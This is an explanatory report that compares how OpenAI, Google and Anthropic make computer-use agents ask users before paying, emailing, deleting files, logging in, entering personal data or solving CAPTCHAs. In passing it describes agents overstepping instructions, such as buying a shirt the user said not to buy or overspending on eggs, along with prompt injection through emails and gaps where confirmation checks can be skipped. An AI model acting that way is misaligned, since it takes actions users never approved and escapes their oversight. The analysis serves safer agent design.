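**Drafts.** OpenAI's rule applies to sending, and an unsent draft normally reaches nobody. Google's sample instruction and its `COMMUNICATION_TOOL` policy may conflict on drafts. In the sample instruction, which Google pairs with the request "Prepare a draft but do not send," the agent writes the full message and stops before clicking "Send". The policy, though, restricts autonomously sending "emails, chat messages, or drafts". Google may mean only that the agent shouldn't send a saved draft on its own. If it also means that the agent shouldn't create one on its own, the user could have to approve the draft and then the email.

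Some software also has no private draft stage. In a shared document, colleagues can see text as the agent types it. Saving a calendar event with guests may send the invitations immediately. In both cases the agent has to ask before typing or saving, because there is no later "Send" button where it could stop.

**Bookings without payment.** A restaurant table for eight may be free to reserve but cost $200 if nobody turns up. A rule that mentions only purchases would not cover this booking. OpenAI explicitly includes bookings for ChatGPT, and Microsoft lists reservations. Google's sample instruction doesn't list bookings separately, but it tells the agent to stop before clicking certain buttons, including "Submit".

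**Recurring subscriptions.** Neither OpenAI nor Google has a separate rule for payments that repeat. A paid subscription comes under financial transactions, since OpenAI's entry on subscribing concerns notifications. The agent asks once, at sign-up, and the merchant then charges the card every month without the agent's involvement. A useful question would therefore state the yearly total as well as the first payment: "$12 today, then $12 a month until you cancel, or $144 a year."

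A free trial is harder to classify because the user pays nothing at sign-up. ChatGPT should still ask for confirmation because the trial creates a financial commitment. An agent that interprets Google's entry on "completing any purchase" literally might not ask, though it would probably have to ask anyway before accepting the site's terms of service.

None of the lists sets a minimum price, so the user must confirm a $3 parking ticket just as they would a $3,000 laptop. For a single small purchase, this looks excessive. If the agent gets one purchase in fifty wrong and the whole $3 is lost each time, the expected loss is six cents per purchase, less than the 20 cents assumed earlier as the value of the attention needed to answer a question.

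The case for asking is stronger when purchases can repeat. An agent stuck in a loop could buy the same ticket a hundred times, and an attacker who knew that payments under $5 needed no approval could split a theft into payments below that amount. A daily limit would address both problems and interrupt the user less, but the lists don't include one. An agent can also pay too much for a single purchase. AARP recounts that in February 2025 Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist. An agent that skipped confirmation because it classed eggs as a trivial purchase would have made the same error.

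**Messages to oneself.** Suppose a user asks an agent to email them a packing list. OpenAI's entry refers to representing the user to a third party, and this email involves no third party. Google's sample instruction lists "sending emails" without qualification, so the agent would ask for confirmation. The main risk is a wrong address, perhaps that of a relative with the same surname. An agent could check the address against the account it is using and send the list without asking, but only OpenAI's wording seems to allow that.

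**Replies dictated word for word.** OpenAI and Google both require confirmation before an agent sends a reply, even when the user has dictated the text and named the recipient. Suppose a user types "Reply to Ana, 'Yes, Thursday at three works.'" The user still hasn't checked how the agent carried out the request. There may be two Anas in the address book, or the agent may have clicked "Reply all" on a thread with forty people. The confirmation request should therefore show who will receive the reply, since repeating the user's own words adds little.

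One of OpenAI's sample instructions for developers may avoid this question by allowing an agent to send sensitive data without asking again if the user's original request gave "narrow, specific consent". It would be strange for an agent to need less approval to send a medical record than to tell Ana that Thursday works. The strict entry on sending probably still applies to both, but a model given only the sample text wouldn't have that entry.

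### The payment and the email in the flight errand

An agent that follows OpenAI's or Google's developer guidance has to stop and ask before pressing the final button to buy the $420 flight, even though the user's request clearly included the payment. ChatGPT has to do the same. Asking at this point lets the user catch a wrong date or airport, which they couldn't do when making the request because the agent hadn't yet chosen a flight. With Gemini in Chrome, the user would see the same completed form and press the button. With Copilot, the user should be watching and may have to enter the card number. With Claude in Chrome, the user would take over for the purchase.

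The email is less clearly specified than the payment, because "let a colleague know" leaves open what to write and how much to include. A short note with the arrival time would do, but the agent plans to send the whole itinerary, which may contain a booking reference. On many airline websites, a booking reference and a surname are enough to change or cancel a trip. A good confirmation request would show the colleague's address, the text and the attachment, so that the user could remove the attachment.

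OpenAI's and Google's rules require the agent to ask again before sending the itinerary, even if the user has just approved the payment. Claude in Chrome would refuse to pay for the flight the user explicitly requested, but in its automatic mode it might send the itinerary without asking.

The agent might also send the itinerary without opening an email program. Many airlines have a box on the confirmation page for sending it to another traveller. If the agent typed the colleague's address there and clicked "Share", the colleague would get the same information by email, but an agent that asks only when it opens an email program would not ask first. OpenAI's entry covers the click because it includes submitting, and Gemini in Chrome should ask because it is about to submit a web form.

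## Rules for deletion, credentials, personal data and legal agreements

Besides paying and sending an email, the agent in the flight errand has to log in, type a passport number, accept the fare conditions and delete a calendar entry. Developers disagree more about steps like these than about purchases and messages. For example, OpenAI lets an agent solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, once the user agrees, while Anthropic doesn't allow Claude in Chrome to get past one at all.

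OpenAI sorts the actions in its integration guide into three groups. The user must perform a few of them personally. For others, the agent must ask for confirmation immediately before acting, whatever the user said earlier. For the rest, such as renaming files, explicit permission in the original request is enough. Google's sample instruction has a single list of actions that the agent must always ask about first.

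### Deleting and moving files

Under OpenAI's rules, an agent must ask just before it deletes any local or cloud data, even if the user has already told it to. It can move or rename files without asking if the user's request explicitly allows this.

Treating moves and deletions differently makes sense because a moved file still exists, but a move can also destroy data. If the agent puts `report.docx` into a folder that already contains a file of that name, the new file may replace the old one. Moving a file into a shared folder may let colleagues open it. In both cases the agent has to recognise that the move also deletes a file or changes who can open it, and ask for confirmation. It is unclear whether dragging a file to the recycle bin counts as moving or deleting.

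Anthropic restricts *permanent* deletion, and its rule depends on how Claude reaches the file:

- **Through Cowork's file tools,** Claude must ask before permanently deleting any file, in every permission mode. The user sees a prompt and has to select "Allow".
- **Through Claude in Chrome,** permanent deletion is off limits whatever the user permits. Anthropic's examples are emptying the trash and deleting emails, files or messages.
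- **Through the screen of the user's computer,** Claude's training steers it away from modifying or deleting files, but, as with money transfers, that is no guarantee.

The protection is weakest when Claude works through the screen, because computer use lacks the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. Users may not know in advance which rule will apply, since Anthropic has Claude try a connected app first, then a browser, and the screen only if neither will work. If a user asks Claude to delete some old invoices, it could ask for confirmation, refuse, or delete them without approval, depending on which tools are available.

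A rule about permanent deletion also doesn't cover overwriting. If Claude sorts a spreadsheet badly and saves it under the same name, the old version may be lost even though Claude deleted nothing. Anthropic advises users to keep backups and give Claude a dedicated working folder, which would help.

In Google's safety system, the `DATA_MODIFICATION` policy "regulates" changes to the file system, data sharing and deletion from storage, and the `SENSITIVE_DATA_MODIFICATION` policy protects health, financial and government records from unauthorised changes. The word "regulates" does not make clear whether the system blocks a deletion or asks the user to confirm it.

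Google's sample instruction lists actions that require the user's confirmation and tells the agent to go ahead with anything else. The list includes downloading files from the web but doesn't mention deletion, so an agent that followed it literally would ask before saving a restaurant menu but not before deleting a folder of photos. The instruction also tells the agent to stop before "the final, irreversible action", which might lead a model to ask about the photos anyway. Developers would do better to add deletion to the list.

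Google's example of switching off the `DATA_MODIFICATION` policy is a request to clean up a folder by archiving old logs. Archiving is easy to reverse, so a developer might reasonably not want the agent to ask about each log. But the same policy covers deletion, so switching it off also removes a check that could catch the agent deleting the logs instead.

Agents that write software often delete files through shell commands, which are text instructions that the operating system carries out immediately. A single command can delete a whole folder without moving it to the recycle bin. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shell commands and file edits follow the conversation's approval settings and the limits of the sandbox, a restricted area where commands run. Whether Codex asks before deleting a folder therefore depends largely on the user's settings. OpenAI also prevents Codex from operating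 terminal windows by mouse and keyboard, because Codex could use them to bypass these controls.

### Logins and passwords

An agent that follows Google's sample instruction asks before logging in to any account and before using passwords or autofill data saved in Chrome. OpenAI doesn't require a separate confirmation if the user asked the agent to visit the site and explicitly allowed it to log in. If a user types "Log in to my electricity account and download the March bill," an agent following OpenAI's rule can log in without asking, but one following Google's instruction still asks at the login page.

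A confirmation question at that point would mostly repeat the user's instruction. It could still help if it showed the web address, because the user might notice that the agent was on an imitation of the electricity company's site. OpenAI's exception covers only the site the user asked to visit, so an agent that recognizes the imitation should stop there too.

Changing a password is one of the few steps that OpenAI reserves for the user. The agent can find the right settings page, but the user has to take the final step, probably because an attacker who got an agent to change a password could lock the user out of the account. OpenAI's list is inconsistent about the computer's own password. It includes that password among the system settings an agent may change after asking, but its entry on password changes requires the user to take over, which is the safer reading.

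Anthropic's advice to developers is mostly about limiting what a login could expose. It suggests keeping login details away from the model. If Claude has to log in, the developer can put the username and password in the prompt between special tags. However, Anthropic warns that access to logged-in applications makes prompt injection more harmful. For tasks that need a logged-in browser, Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends using a dedicated account with few privileges and having a person check actions that change the account. For instance, a shop could give Claude an account that can look up orders but can't issue refunds.

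A password manager can let the user approve a login without giving the agent the password. When Claude needs to sign in to a site, 1Password shows the user which saved login Claude has requested. The user can approve it, choose a different one or refuse. After approval, 1Password fills in the login while Claude stops reading the page. Claude learns which login it used, but the password and any one-time code never reach the model. This keeps the password private, as a hand-off to the user would, without making the user type anything. The feature is off by default for organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans.

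These rules matter less when the user is already signed in. Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, with whatever accounts are open there. Claude's desktop app has a separate browser, and Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes an "Import cookies" button that copies logins into it from the user's usual browser. Every site is selected by default, although Anthropic labels banking, email and sign-in sites and lists them first. Claude can then use those logins in later sessions on the same computer.

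Someone who clicks through that list in a hurry could give Claude access to dozens of accounts at once. After that, Claude no longer reaches a login step where it could ask for confirmation. Anthropic partly makes up for this by having Claude request permission before it first acts on each site.

Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from creating new accounts, and Google's `ACCOUNT_CREATION` policy restricts agents from registering on websites by themselves. OpenAI has no entry for account creation, but signing up normally involves providing contact details and submitting a form, and OpenAI has rules for both.

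### Personal data

OpenAI's definition of sensitive data is broad. It includes:

- contact information and precise location;
- legal, medical and financial information;
- government identifiers and biometrics, such as fingerprints;
- passwords, one-time codes and API keys, which give software access to an account;
- browsing history, logs and similar records of activity.

The agent must get the user's approval before it types such data into a form, opens a web address that contains them or shares them with someone new. Typing the data requires approval even if the agent never presses "Submit". In its request, the agent must state what data it will share, with whom and why. Since contact information is on the list, the rule applies to almost every web form, including one that asks only for an email address.

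Google's sample instruction covers fewer kinds of data but more kinds of action. The agent must ask before revealing or changing a sensitive identifier, such as a social security, bank account or credit card number. It must also ask before accessing health, financial or government records, such as medical history, tax forms or passport status.

If a user wants to know when their passport expires and the answer is on a government website, Google's agent has to ask before it opens the record. OpenAI's rule on sensitive data covers sharing, so its agent could read the date without asking if it was already logged in. But OpenAI's agent would have to ask before entering the user's phone number on a restaurant's booking form, because OpenAI counts the number as sensitive. Google doesn't name phone numbers among its identifiers, so its agent could enter one without asking.

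Google's rule on reading reduces the risk of leaks, because an agent can't leak a record it never opened. Reading can also expose personal data to the model's developer. OpenAI's software sends page text or screenshots to the company as the agent works, and Anthropic warns that anything visible in Claude's browser tabs becomes part of the conversation. Asking the user for confirmation before typing protects them from the website but doesn't change what the developer receives. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

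Anthropic's rules on entering personal data with Claude in Chrome conflict. Under the permissions guide, Claude needs explicit permission in any mode to enter "potentially sensitive information", and may not handle sensitive credit card or ID data at all. In its safety advice, Anthropic says both that Claude confirms with the user before entering sensitive information and that Claude may not enter sensitive data. Most plausibly, Claude can enter a home address after asking, but can't enter card numbers or ID data. Anthropic doesn't define "sensitive", so it's unclear whether Claude may enter an item such as a date of birth.

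#### The ban on guessing

OpenAI also tells agents never to "infer, guess, or fabricate" sensitive data. They may use only values that the user has provided or explicitly authorised. Suppose an airline's form requires a date of birth and the user has mentioned only that they are 41. If the agent entered 1 January of a likely year, the form would accept it, but the ticket would not match the user's passport, and the user might not discover the error until they reached the airport.

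Asking for approval afterwards is poor protection against invented values, because a made-up date looks just like a real one. The ban on inventing values requires the agent to ask for the missing value instead.

The word "infer" makes the rule very strict. An agent that looks up the postcode for an address the user has given is inferring contact information, although the result is usually right and saves the user some trouble. A model with good judgement would probably look up the postcode. The rule also doesn't prevent copying errors.

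Software can enforce the rule for simple tasks. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, the model fills in a visitor badge form, and the program lets it type only the name "Mira". This works because the developer knows the correct value in advance, which developers of general assistants rarely do.

#### Medical actions

OpenAI's list of actions that always require the user's confirmation has a separate entry for "taking medical-care actions". OpenAI gives no examples, so the phrase could cover anything from booking a check-up to requesting a repeat prescription. Google's entry on health is about records, so its agent might ask the user to confirm a prescription request only if it had to pay or open the patient's file. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to process medical information.

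### Agreements, CAPTCHAs and age checks

| Action | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept terms of service | No separate entry | Ask | Advises developers to have a person confirm |
| Respond to a cookie banner | No entry | Ask, or user takes over | Advises developers to have a person confirm |
| Solve a CAPTCHA | Ask | Sample forbids solving, but also says to ask | Off limits in Claude in Chrome |
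| Pass an age check | Approval in the request is enough | No separate entry | No separate entry |

**Terms of service.** Google's sample instruction says the agent is "FORBIDDEN" from accepting terms of service, privacy policies, software licences or other contracts for the user, but the next sentence tells it to ask the user to confirm "before performing these actions". An agent can't follow both literally. Google's `LEGAL_TERMS_AND_AGREEMENTS` policy is clearer. It prevents the model from accepting terms *autonomously*, which suggests the model may accept them after the user agrees.

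Anthropic advises developers to have a person confirm anything that requires affirmative consent, such as terms of service. OpenAI's list for developers doesn't mention terms, but accepting a contract is arguably a way of "representing the user to a third party", which OpenAI always wants confirmed. ChatGPT should also ask before any action that creates a legal commitment. Developers who want to be sure can add terms to the list.

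A user's agreement means little if the user hasn't seen the terms, and few people read long terms before buying something, with or without an agent. The agent could improve on the usual tick box by pointing out the two or three conditions that matter, such as a cancellation fee or automatic renewal.

**Cookie banners.** Google is stricter about cookies than about contracts. Its `USER_CONSENT_MANAGEMENT` policy "requires user takeover" for cookie banners and privacy prompts, so the user would have to click personally, even to reject cookies. This seems excessive, because a wrong choice usually does little harm and the user can clear the cookies afterwards. An agent comparing fares on twelve websites could have to interrupt the user twelve times.

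A user-set default for cookie banners, such as "reject everything optional", would protect privacy with fewer interruptions, but none of the three companies mentions one in its lists.

**CAPTCHAs.** OpenAI requires the agent to ask the user for confirmation immediately before solving a CAPTCHA, and its guide from the time of GPT-5.4 did too. Google's sample says the agent must never try to solve one "even if you are capable", but again adds that it should ask the user to confirm first.

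An example in an earlier version of Google's documentation shows how a confirmation request could mislead the user. The model proposes to click an "I'm not a robot" checkbox. The safety system marks the click as requiring confirmation, and its explanation includes a request for the user to complete the challenge. In Google's sample code, however, the program clicks the checkbox itself once the user types "yes". The user may think they have agreed to complete the challenge themselves, when they have actually allowed the agent to declare that it isn't a robot.

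As with impersonation, the user's confirmation is the wrong safeguard for CAPTCHAs, because a CAPTCHA protects the website, not the user. Anthropic's ban avoids this problem, and so would a hand-off, in which the user solves the CAPTCHA. OpenAI requires a hand-off for some other barriers, including paywalls and browser warnings about insecure connections, but doesn't explain why a paywall deserves more protection than a CAPTCHA.

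**Age checks.** OpenAI lets an agent pass an age check without asking again if the user's request explicitly allows it. A wine shop may only require a click on "I am over 18", but another site may require a photo of a driving licence, which the agent would also need approval to share because it contains government identifiers. The agent may not invent a date of birth to pass either check.

OpenAI treats "are you sure?" warnings from other companies' software in the same way. This shouldn't weaken the rule on deletion. If a website asks "Are you sure you want to delete this album?", the agent still has to ask the user whether to delete it.

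### Software, shared access and system settings

**Installing software.** OpenAI's list requires an agent to ask before it installs or runs anything newly downloaded, including scripts and browser extensions. If the model wrote the code, the user can approve running it in the original request. This distinction guards against malicious software from strangers, but the model's own script may download and run someone else's program, and the agent needs to ask before that step too.

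Google has no specific rule for installing software, but an agent following its sample instruction would usually have to ask earlier, before downloading or saving files from the web or accepting a licence agreement. Claude in Chrome also asks before downloads, and may not download from untrusted sources. OpenAI has no rule about merely downloading a file. An agent saving a boarding pass as a PDF would need approval under Google's and Anthropic's rules but not under OpenAI's.

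The companies largely agree that agents should ask before sharing data or changing permissions. OpenAI requires the agent to always ask before changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access such as API keys. Anthropic requires explicit permission for changing permission settings and for "granting authorizations", even on websites where the user has chosen "Always allow". Google's sample requires confirmation before sharing files or data with any third party.

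The agreement is sensible because a mistake here, like the misdated medication reminder, is easy to reverse but hard to notice. For example, an agent that needs to send one photo might share the whole folder with anyone who has the link. The link would keep working after the task ends, and nothing on the user's screen would change. A useful request for approval would name the folder and say who will be able to open it and for how long.

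Two of OpenAI's entries conflict when a website, such as a news site, triggers the browser's prompt to allow notifications. Under the entry on browser permission prompts, which also covers requests to use the camera, the agent needs no further confirmation if the user's request already approved the permission. Under the entry on subscribing to notifications, the agent must always ask the user first.

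**System settings.** OpenAI requires the agent to ask the user before changing a VPN, the operating system's security settings or the computer's password. Codex can't approve security and privacy prompts on the user's Mac or authenticate as an administrator, so the user has to do both. But it can unlock a locked Mac during a task if the user has turned on that feature. It then covers the displays while it works and locks the Mac again if anyone touches the keyboard or mouse.

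Anthropic bans Claude in Chrome from modifying system files. Google supports agents that operate a whole desktop, but neither its policies nor its sample instruction has an entry for system settings. If an agent turned off a firewall to make a download work, the download might be the only action on Google's list.

Codex and Claude also ask before they use each application on the user's computer. This mainly limits which applications an agent can use, rather than what it can do in them. Permission to use a photo app, for example, doesn't necessarily include permission to delete photos. The limit can also fail. Anthropic warns that if Claude clicks a link in an email app, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome.

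### The four remaining steps of the flight errand

The user asked the agent for a flight and didn't mention logging in. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent should ask before logging in unless the user sent it to the airline's site and allowed it to sign in. Google's sample requires the agent to ask either way. With Claude in Chrome, the user may already be signed in, so the agent doesn't need to log in. Otherwise, the user can sign in personally or approve a request from 1Password.

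OpenAI's agent has to ask before typing the user's passport number, unless the user has already approved that use. Google doesn't list passport numbers among its examples of identifiers, but they resemble social security numbers, so its agent should ask too. With Claude in Chrome, the user has to type the number because it is ID data. Cowork can't save it for the next trip because Anthropic excludes government ID numbers from Claude's memory.

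Google's agent must ask before accepting the **fare conditions**. Under OpenAI's rules, the safest course is to include them in the question about the payment, since the same click commits the user to both. For example, the agent could ask, "Pay $420 for this flight? The fare is non-refundable, and changing the date costs $90." This gives the user a chance to pick another ticket.

OpenAI's agent has to ask before deleting a calendar entry for an old trip, because the entry is cloud data. Google's sample instruction doesn't mention deletion, and it's unclear whether a policy about files and storage covers calendar entries. Anthropic's ban in Claude in Chrome covers permanent deletions, but its examples don't include calendar entries. If the calendar keeps deleted entries in a bin for a month, Claude in its automatic mode might delete the entry without asking.

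## When the agent asks and what counts as approval given in advance

OpenAI and Google both have the agent ask for confirmation when it reaches a step that requires it, rather than ask all its questions before it starts. OpenAI tells developers that the agent should first do whatever work it safely can, then ask immediately before the next risky action. Google's sample instruction has the agent navigate, fill out forms and write messages, then stop before a click such as "Send" or "Confirm Purchase".

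Asking late gives the user something definite to approve, such as the 9:40 for $420, instead of an unknown flight at an unknown price.

But the user may have left by then. Someone who hands over the errand and goes into a two-hour meeting could come back to an unanswered question and a sold-out flight. The agent can reduce this risk by asking its clarifying questions early, as in the London trip example, and leaving only the confirmation for the end.

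To stop just before an action that needs confirmation, the application has to recognise it. Google's `type` command can optionally press Enter after the text, which submits the form on many websites. A single command can then fill in the last field and submit the form, so an application that looks only for clicks on a "Submit" button would miss it. In Google's tool for the older Gemini 2.5 model, typing pressed Enter by default, but in the current tool it doesn't. When a model returns several actions at once, OpenAI has the application stop before the first one that needs confirmation.

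### The passport form under two rules

OpenAI and Google disagree about whether it is safe for an agent to fill in a form, such as the airline's passenger details page, which includes a field for a passport number.

Under Google's sample instruction, the agent enters all the necessary information and asks the user before the final click. The user answers one question and can first check the completed form for mistakes, such as a wrong digit in a passport number.

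But airlines often spread a booking over several pages, and clicking "Continue" on the passenger page usually sends its contents to the airline. If the agent waits for the "Confirm Purchase" button, the airline will already have the passport number by the time the user is asked to confirm. Google's list of actions that need permission also includes "revealing" sensitive identifiers, which could be a reason to ask earlier. The instruction leaves unclear whether typing a number counts as revealing it, so two models given the same instruction could stop at different points.

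OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, so its agent needs approval before it starts typing. In OpenAI's sample instruction, this is an exception to the rule against asking early. The agent would then ask again before paying.

The rule makes technical sense because a web page can read text before anyone submits it. A script on the page can register an *event listener*, a function that the browser runs when a certain event occurs, such as a key press. The function can read the key and immediately send it to a server. If the user then tells the agent not to continue, the agent can clear the field, but it can't recall what the script has already sent.

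*Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is on about 15,000 sites drawn from the million most popular. Scripts from outside companies listened for keystrokes on 38.5% of the sites, and on at least 3.2% they sent what the visitor had typed to an outside company's server. The study also found that companies sent marketing emails to addresses that visitors had typed into a form but never submitted.

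The lower figure is more relevant because a listener can have harmless uses. It is a minimum, and it excludes text that a site's own scripts send to the site's own server. But the sample covers websites in general, so the rate for airline booking pages could be quite different.

OpenAI's rule makes little difference if the site is genuine and the user would have said yes anyway, because the airline gets the passport number either way. It matters more when the site is an imitation, or when the user would rather not give this airline the number. The drawback is an extra question, which the user has to answer before they can check what the agent typed. The agent can still let them check by showing the completed form when it asks about the payment.

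### What the question has to say

Under OpenAI's guide, an agent has to explain the action, the risk and how it will apply the data or change. When it shares personal data, it also has to name the data, the recipient and the reason. For the passport form, the agent might write: "May I enter your passport number and phone number on the airline's booking form? It needs them to issue the ticket, and I can't take them back afterwards."

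OpenAI's own earlier example, in the *Operator System Card*, falls short of this. A user asks Operator to delete all emails under the label "GitHub Notifications". Operator selects them, says it is about to delete them, and asks, "Should I proceed?" It doesn't say how many emails it has selected or whether the user could get them back. The screenshot shows two selected emails, but a user with 2,000 would have received the same question.

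The explanation that Google's safety system shows users can also be inadequate. Google's example, "Must check check-box", describes the click but not what the user would be agreeing to. The accompanying sample function is a placeholder that prints the explanation and then returns `CONTINUE` without waiting for an answer. If a developer copied it unchanged, the agent would proceed without the user's approval.

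Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), an Amazon Web Services guide for software designers, gives examples of approval requests. In one, the agent asks to release new software and explains that traffic will move to the new version over about 10 minutes and that the user has 24 hours to switch back to the old one. For an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, the user may also have to type a confirmation phrase before the "Allow" button works. Designers should never preselect the approve button for a risky action, because a stray press of Enter could then approve it.

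Cloudscape Design System also recommends that if the user never answers, the request should expire and the agent should report that nothing happened. Otherwise, a user might return the next morning and approve a request based on a fare that no longer exists.

OpenAI's sample instruction lets the agent ask about several risky actions in one question if they are imminent and well defined, but not about unclear future steps. The passport number and phone number belong on the same form, so the agent can ask about both together. It could include the payment only if the price were already final. If the airline still has to offer seats and luggage, the total is unknown, and a yes to "enter my details and pay" would approve an amount the user hasn't seen. The question about the email to the colleague also has to wait, because the itinerary doesn't exist until the airline confirms the booking.

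### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's three groups of actions differ in how much the user's original request can settle:

- **Hand-off required** (two entries in OpenAI's guide): neither the request nor a later yes is enough.
- **Always confirm at action time** (nine entries): the request only allows the agent to prepare the action.
- **Advance approval can be enough** (eight entries): an explicit request settles the matter, but if the approval is missing or unclear, the agent asks right before acting.

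A single task can involve more than one level. If a user types "Apply for this job and attach my CV", the agent can upload the CV without asking, but it has to ask before submitting the application.

All 19 entries were in the same groups in OpenAI's June 2026 guide. Since then, OpenAI has released more capable models without moving any action to a more permissive level, but it has changed the advice around the lists. In June, it told developers to treat confirmation as part of their product's design. It now tells them to apply the rules in the application and the environment where actions run, which makes the rules depend less on the model following them.

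Google's sample instruction has no equivalent of the third level. The closest option in Google's guidance is to switch off a safety policy, but the developer, not the user, gives that advance approval.

### What a request can approve in advance

Instructions on a website can't authorise an agent to act, and OpenAI applies the same rule to all third-party content, including emails and calendar invitations. But if the user typed the instructions, the agent should accept them as the user's real intent, even for a high-risk action.

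Text that the user pastes, quotes or uploads also counts as third-party content, because someone else may have written it. This can be too strict. A user who pastes in a to-do list they wrote may have to approve steps that the agent would have taken without asking if they had typed them directly. The extra question is still reasonable, because an agent usually can't tell who wrote a pasted list.

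Approval is harder to judge when the user's instruction refers to someone else's text. Suppose a user types "Do what Sam's email asks", and the email includes a request to upload the March accounts to a shared folder. The user may not know about the upload. Under OpenAI's rules, the approval is at best unclear, so the agent should describe the upload and ask. Asking also gives the user a chance to notice if an attacker wrote the email in Sam's name.

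"Book the cheapest flight" clearly asks for a purchase, but under OpenAI's rules no wording can approve the payment in advance. The wording does matter for the other steps. For example, the agent may share sensitive data without asking only if the user has "explicitly approved the specific data use." The table applies OpenAI's rules to three versions of the request, which differ in how much they specify.

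| Request | Log in | Type the passport number | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Book the cheapest flight to Lisbon" | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| "Log in to my airline account and book the cheapest flight to Lisbon" | Go ahead | Ask | Ask |
| "Log in to my airline account, book the cheapest flight to Lisbon and put my passport number on the form" | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask |

The user hasn't chosen an airline yet, so their first request can't count as approval to give this one their passport number, even though the airline needs it.

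A user who asks for the "cheapest" flight also doesn't know which one the agent will choose. It might leave at 5 a.m., include an 11-hour stop and cost $6 less than a direct flight. Asking the user before payment is therefore useful even though the instruction was clear. It would be much less useful if the user had named the flight, the date and the price.

### Permissions that outlast one action

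OpenAI ties advance approval to the initial prompt, which suggests that the approval ends with the task. Longer permissions usually come from settings. When an agent requests a tool, Cloudscape Design System lets the user allow it this time, for this chat, or always. It doesn't offer this choice for a single consequential action, because the permission would not be used again.

Claude in Chrome offers a similar choice for websites. According to Anthropic, "Allow this action" covers one action, while "Always allow actions on this site" lets Claude continue without asking each time, except for a few protected actions such as downloads. Codex has an "Always allow" option for each application on the user's computer. Users can withdraw this permission in the settings, and Codex may still ask before sensitive or disruptive actions. OpenAI advises users to stay present when a task involves payment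 or password settings.

If a user always allows Claude to act on an airline's site so that it can compare fares, Claude can also more easily change a seat on an existing booking. Anthropic warns that Claude may take unintended actions across a site with this permission. It recommends the permission only for sites that the user completely trusts, though trusting a site gives little protection against Claude's own mistakes.

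Coding agents have *permission modes*, which change the rules for a whole session. A programmer may need an agent to run hundreds of commands, so approving each one would take much of the time that the agent saves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes as follows:

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking |
|---|---|
| `default` | Reads files |
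| `acceptEdits` | Reads and edits files |
| `plan` | Reads files in order to plan changes |
| `auto` | Takes any action, with automatic safety checks in the background |
| `dontAsk` | Uses only tools that the user has approved in advance |
| `bypassPermissions` | Takes any action, with no checks |

Two of the mode names are misleading. Despite its permissive name, `dontAsk` makes Claude Code deny any action it would otherwise ask about, according to Anthropic, which is useful for work that runs overnight, when nobody is there to answer. Even in `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve a few actions that need approval in every mode. A programmer can also write rules that block particular tools, and Anthropic says these apply in every mode.

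In Claude Code, the user can't change any of this by talking to the model. Anthropic states that the program enforces the permission rules and that prompts affect only what Claude tries to do, so typing "stop asking me" doesn't change the mode. At OpenAI's third level, by contrast, a sentence in the prompt is the approval. A prompt can express a narrower permission than a setting can, such as "use my passport number, but only on this form". But a setting is harder for an attacker to change, since a malicious web page might influence the model but can't operate the user's keyboard.

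Settings are also easy to forget. Claude's side panel in Chrome keeps the mode the user last chose for future sessions. Someone who turns off approvals for one tedious job could still have them off a week later, during a job with more at stake. In Claude Code, approval lasts longer for shell commands than for file edits, even though shell commands can do more damage. *Permission Modes*, an independent guide, reports that "Don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but stays in force in the project's folder for shell commands.

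### Signed spending limits

For purchases, sellers and payment companies can check the user's approval themselves instead of relying on the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lets them do this through *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

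If the user is present, they see the final order and approve it. The mandate then contains a *hash* of the order, a short code computed from its contents. If the fare rises from $420 to $460 after approval, the new order produces a different code and the seller has to reject the mandate. Rechecking the position of a button wouldn't catch this price change.

If the user wants to leave, they approve limits instead:

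1. The agent drafts the limits, and a separate approval screen shows them to the user.
2. The user proves their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs the limits.
3. The agent later puts together an order that it believes is within the limits, and signs it with its own key.
4. The seller checks the order and the payment companies check the payment. Either can refuse.

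AP2 bars language models from running the approval screen, presumably because a model could describe the limits wrongly, by mistake or because of a prompt injection, and the user would then sign something they hadn't understood. AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign on the user's behalf. This weakens the protection, because the seller has to trust the company's word that the user agreed.

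AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that a user can set, including a maximum amount, permitted sellers, permitted cards and a range of dates. For repeated purchases, the user can also set a frequency and a total budget. In one example, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at a single shop for one hour, and the agent spends $199. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish.

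AP2 defines the maximum amount in cents, but one of its examples gives it in dollars. If one company's software wrote the limit in cents and another's read it as dollars, a $200 limit could become $20,000.

"Book the cheapest flight" would not work as a limit, because an airline can't check that every other airline charges more. It can check that a fare is below a set price, such as $420, so the user would have to sign a maximum price and trust the agent to look for a lower fare. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a seller that can't tell whether an order meets a limit can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact order.

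An agent that followed OpenAI's guide would ask immediately before paying, even with a signed mandate, because the guide makes no exception for limits approved in advance. Asking just before payment is safer for a flight the user cares about, but a signed mandate is more practical for a concert ticket that goes on sale at 3 a.m.

Broad permission can also undermine a narrow instruction. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the user gave the agent access to their account, including checkout, weeks earlier. The shop never receives the instruction not to buy, which stays in the agent company's systems.

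Luitel proposes sending each task's limits along with it, so that the shop could see "no purchase" and refuse. AP2 can do part of this, but only if the shop asks for a mandate. A shop that accepts an ordinary login and a saved card would never see one. Luitel adds that AP2 can show which limits the user approved, but doesn't determine who bears the loss if something goes wrong.

### Watch mode

If the user has signed a limit in advance, the agent can keep working after they leave. Operator's watch mode instead paused the agent when the user left and showed a warning with two choices, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". The agent could resume once the user was back.

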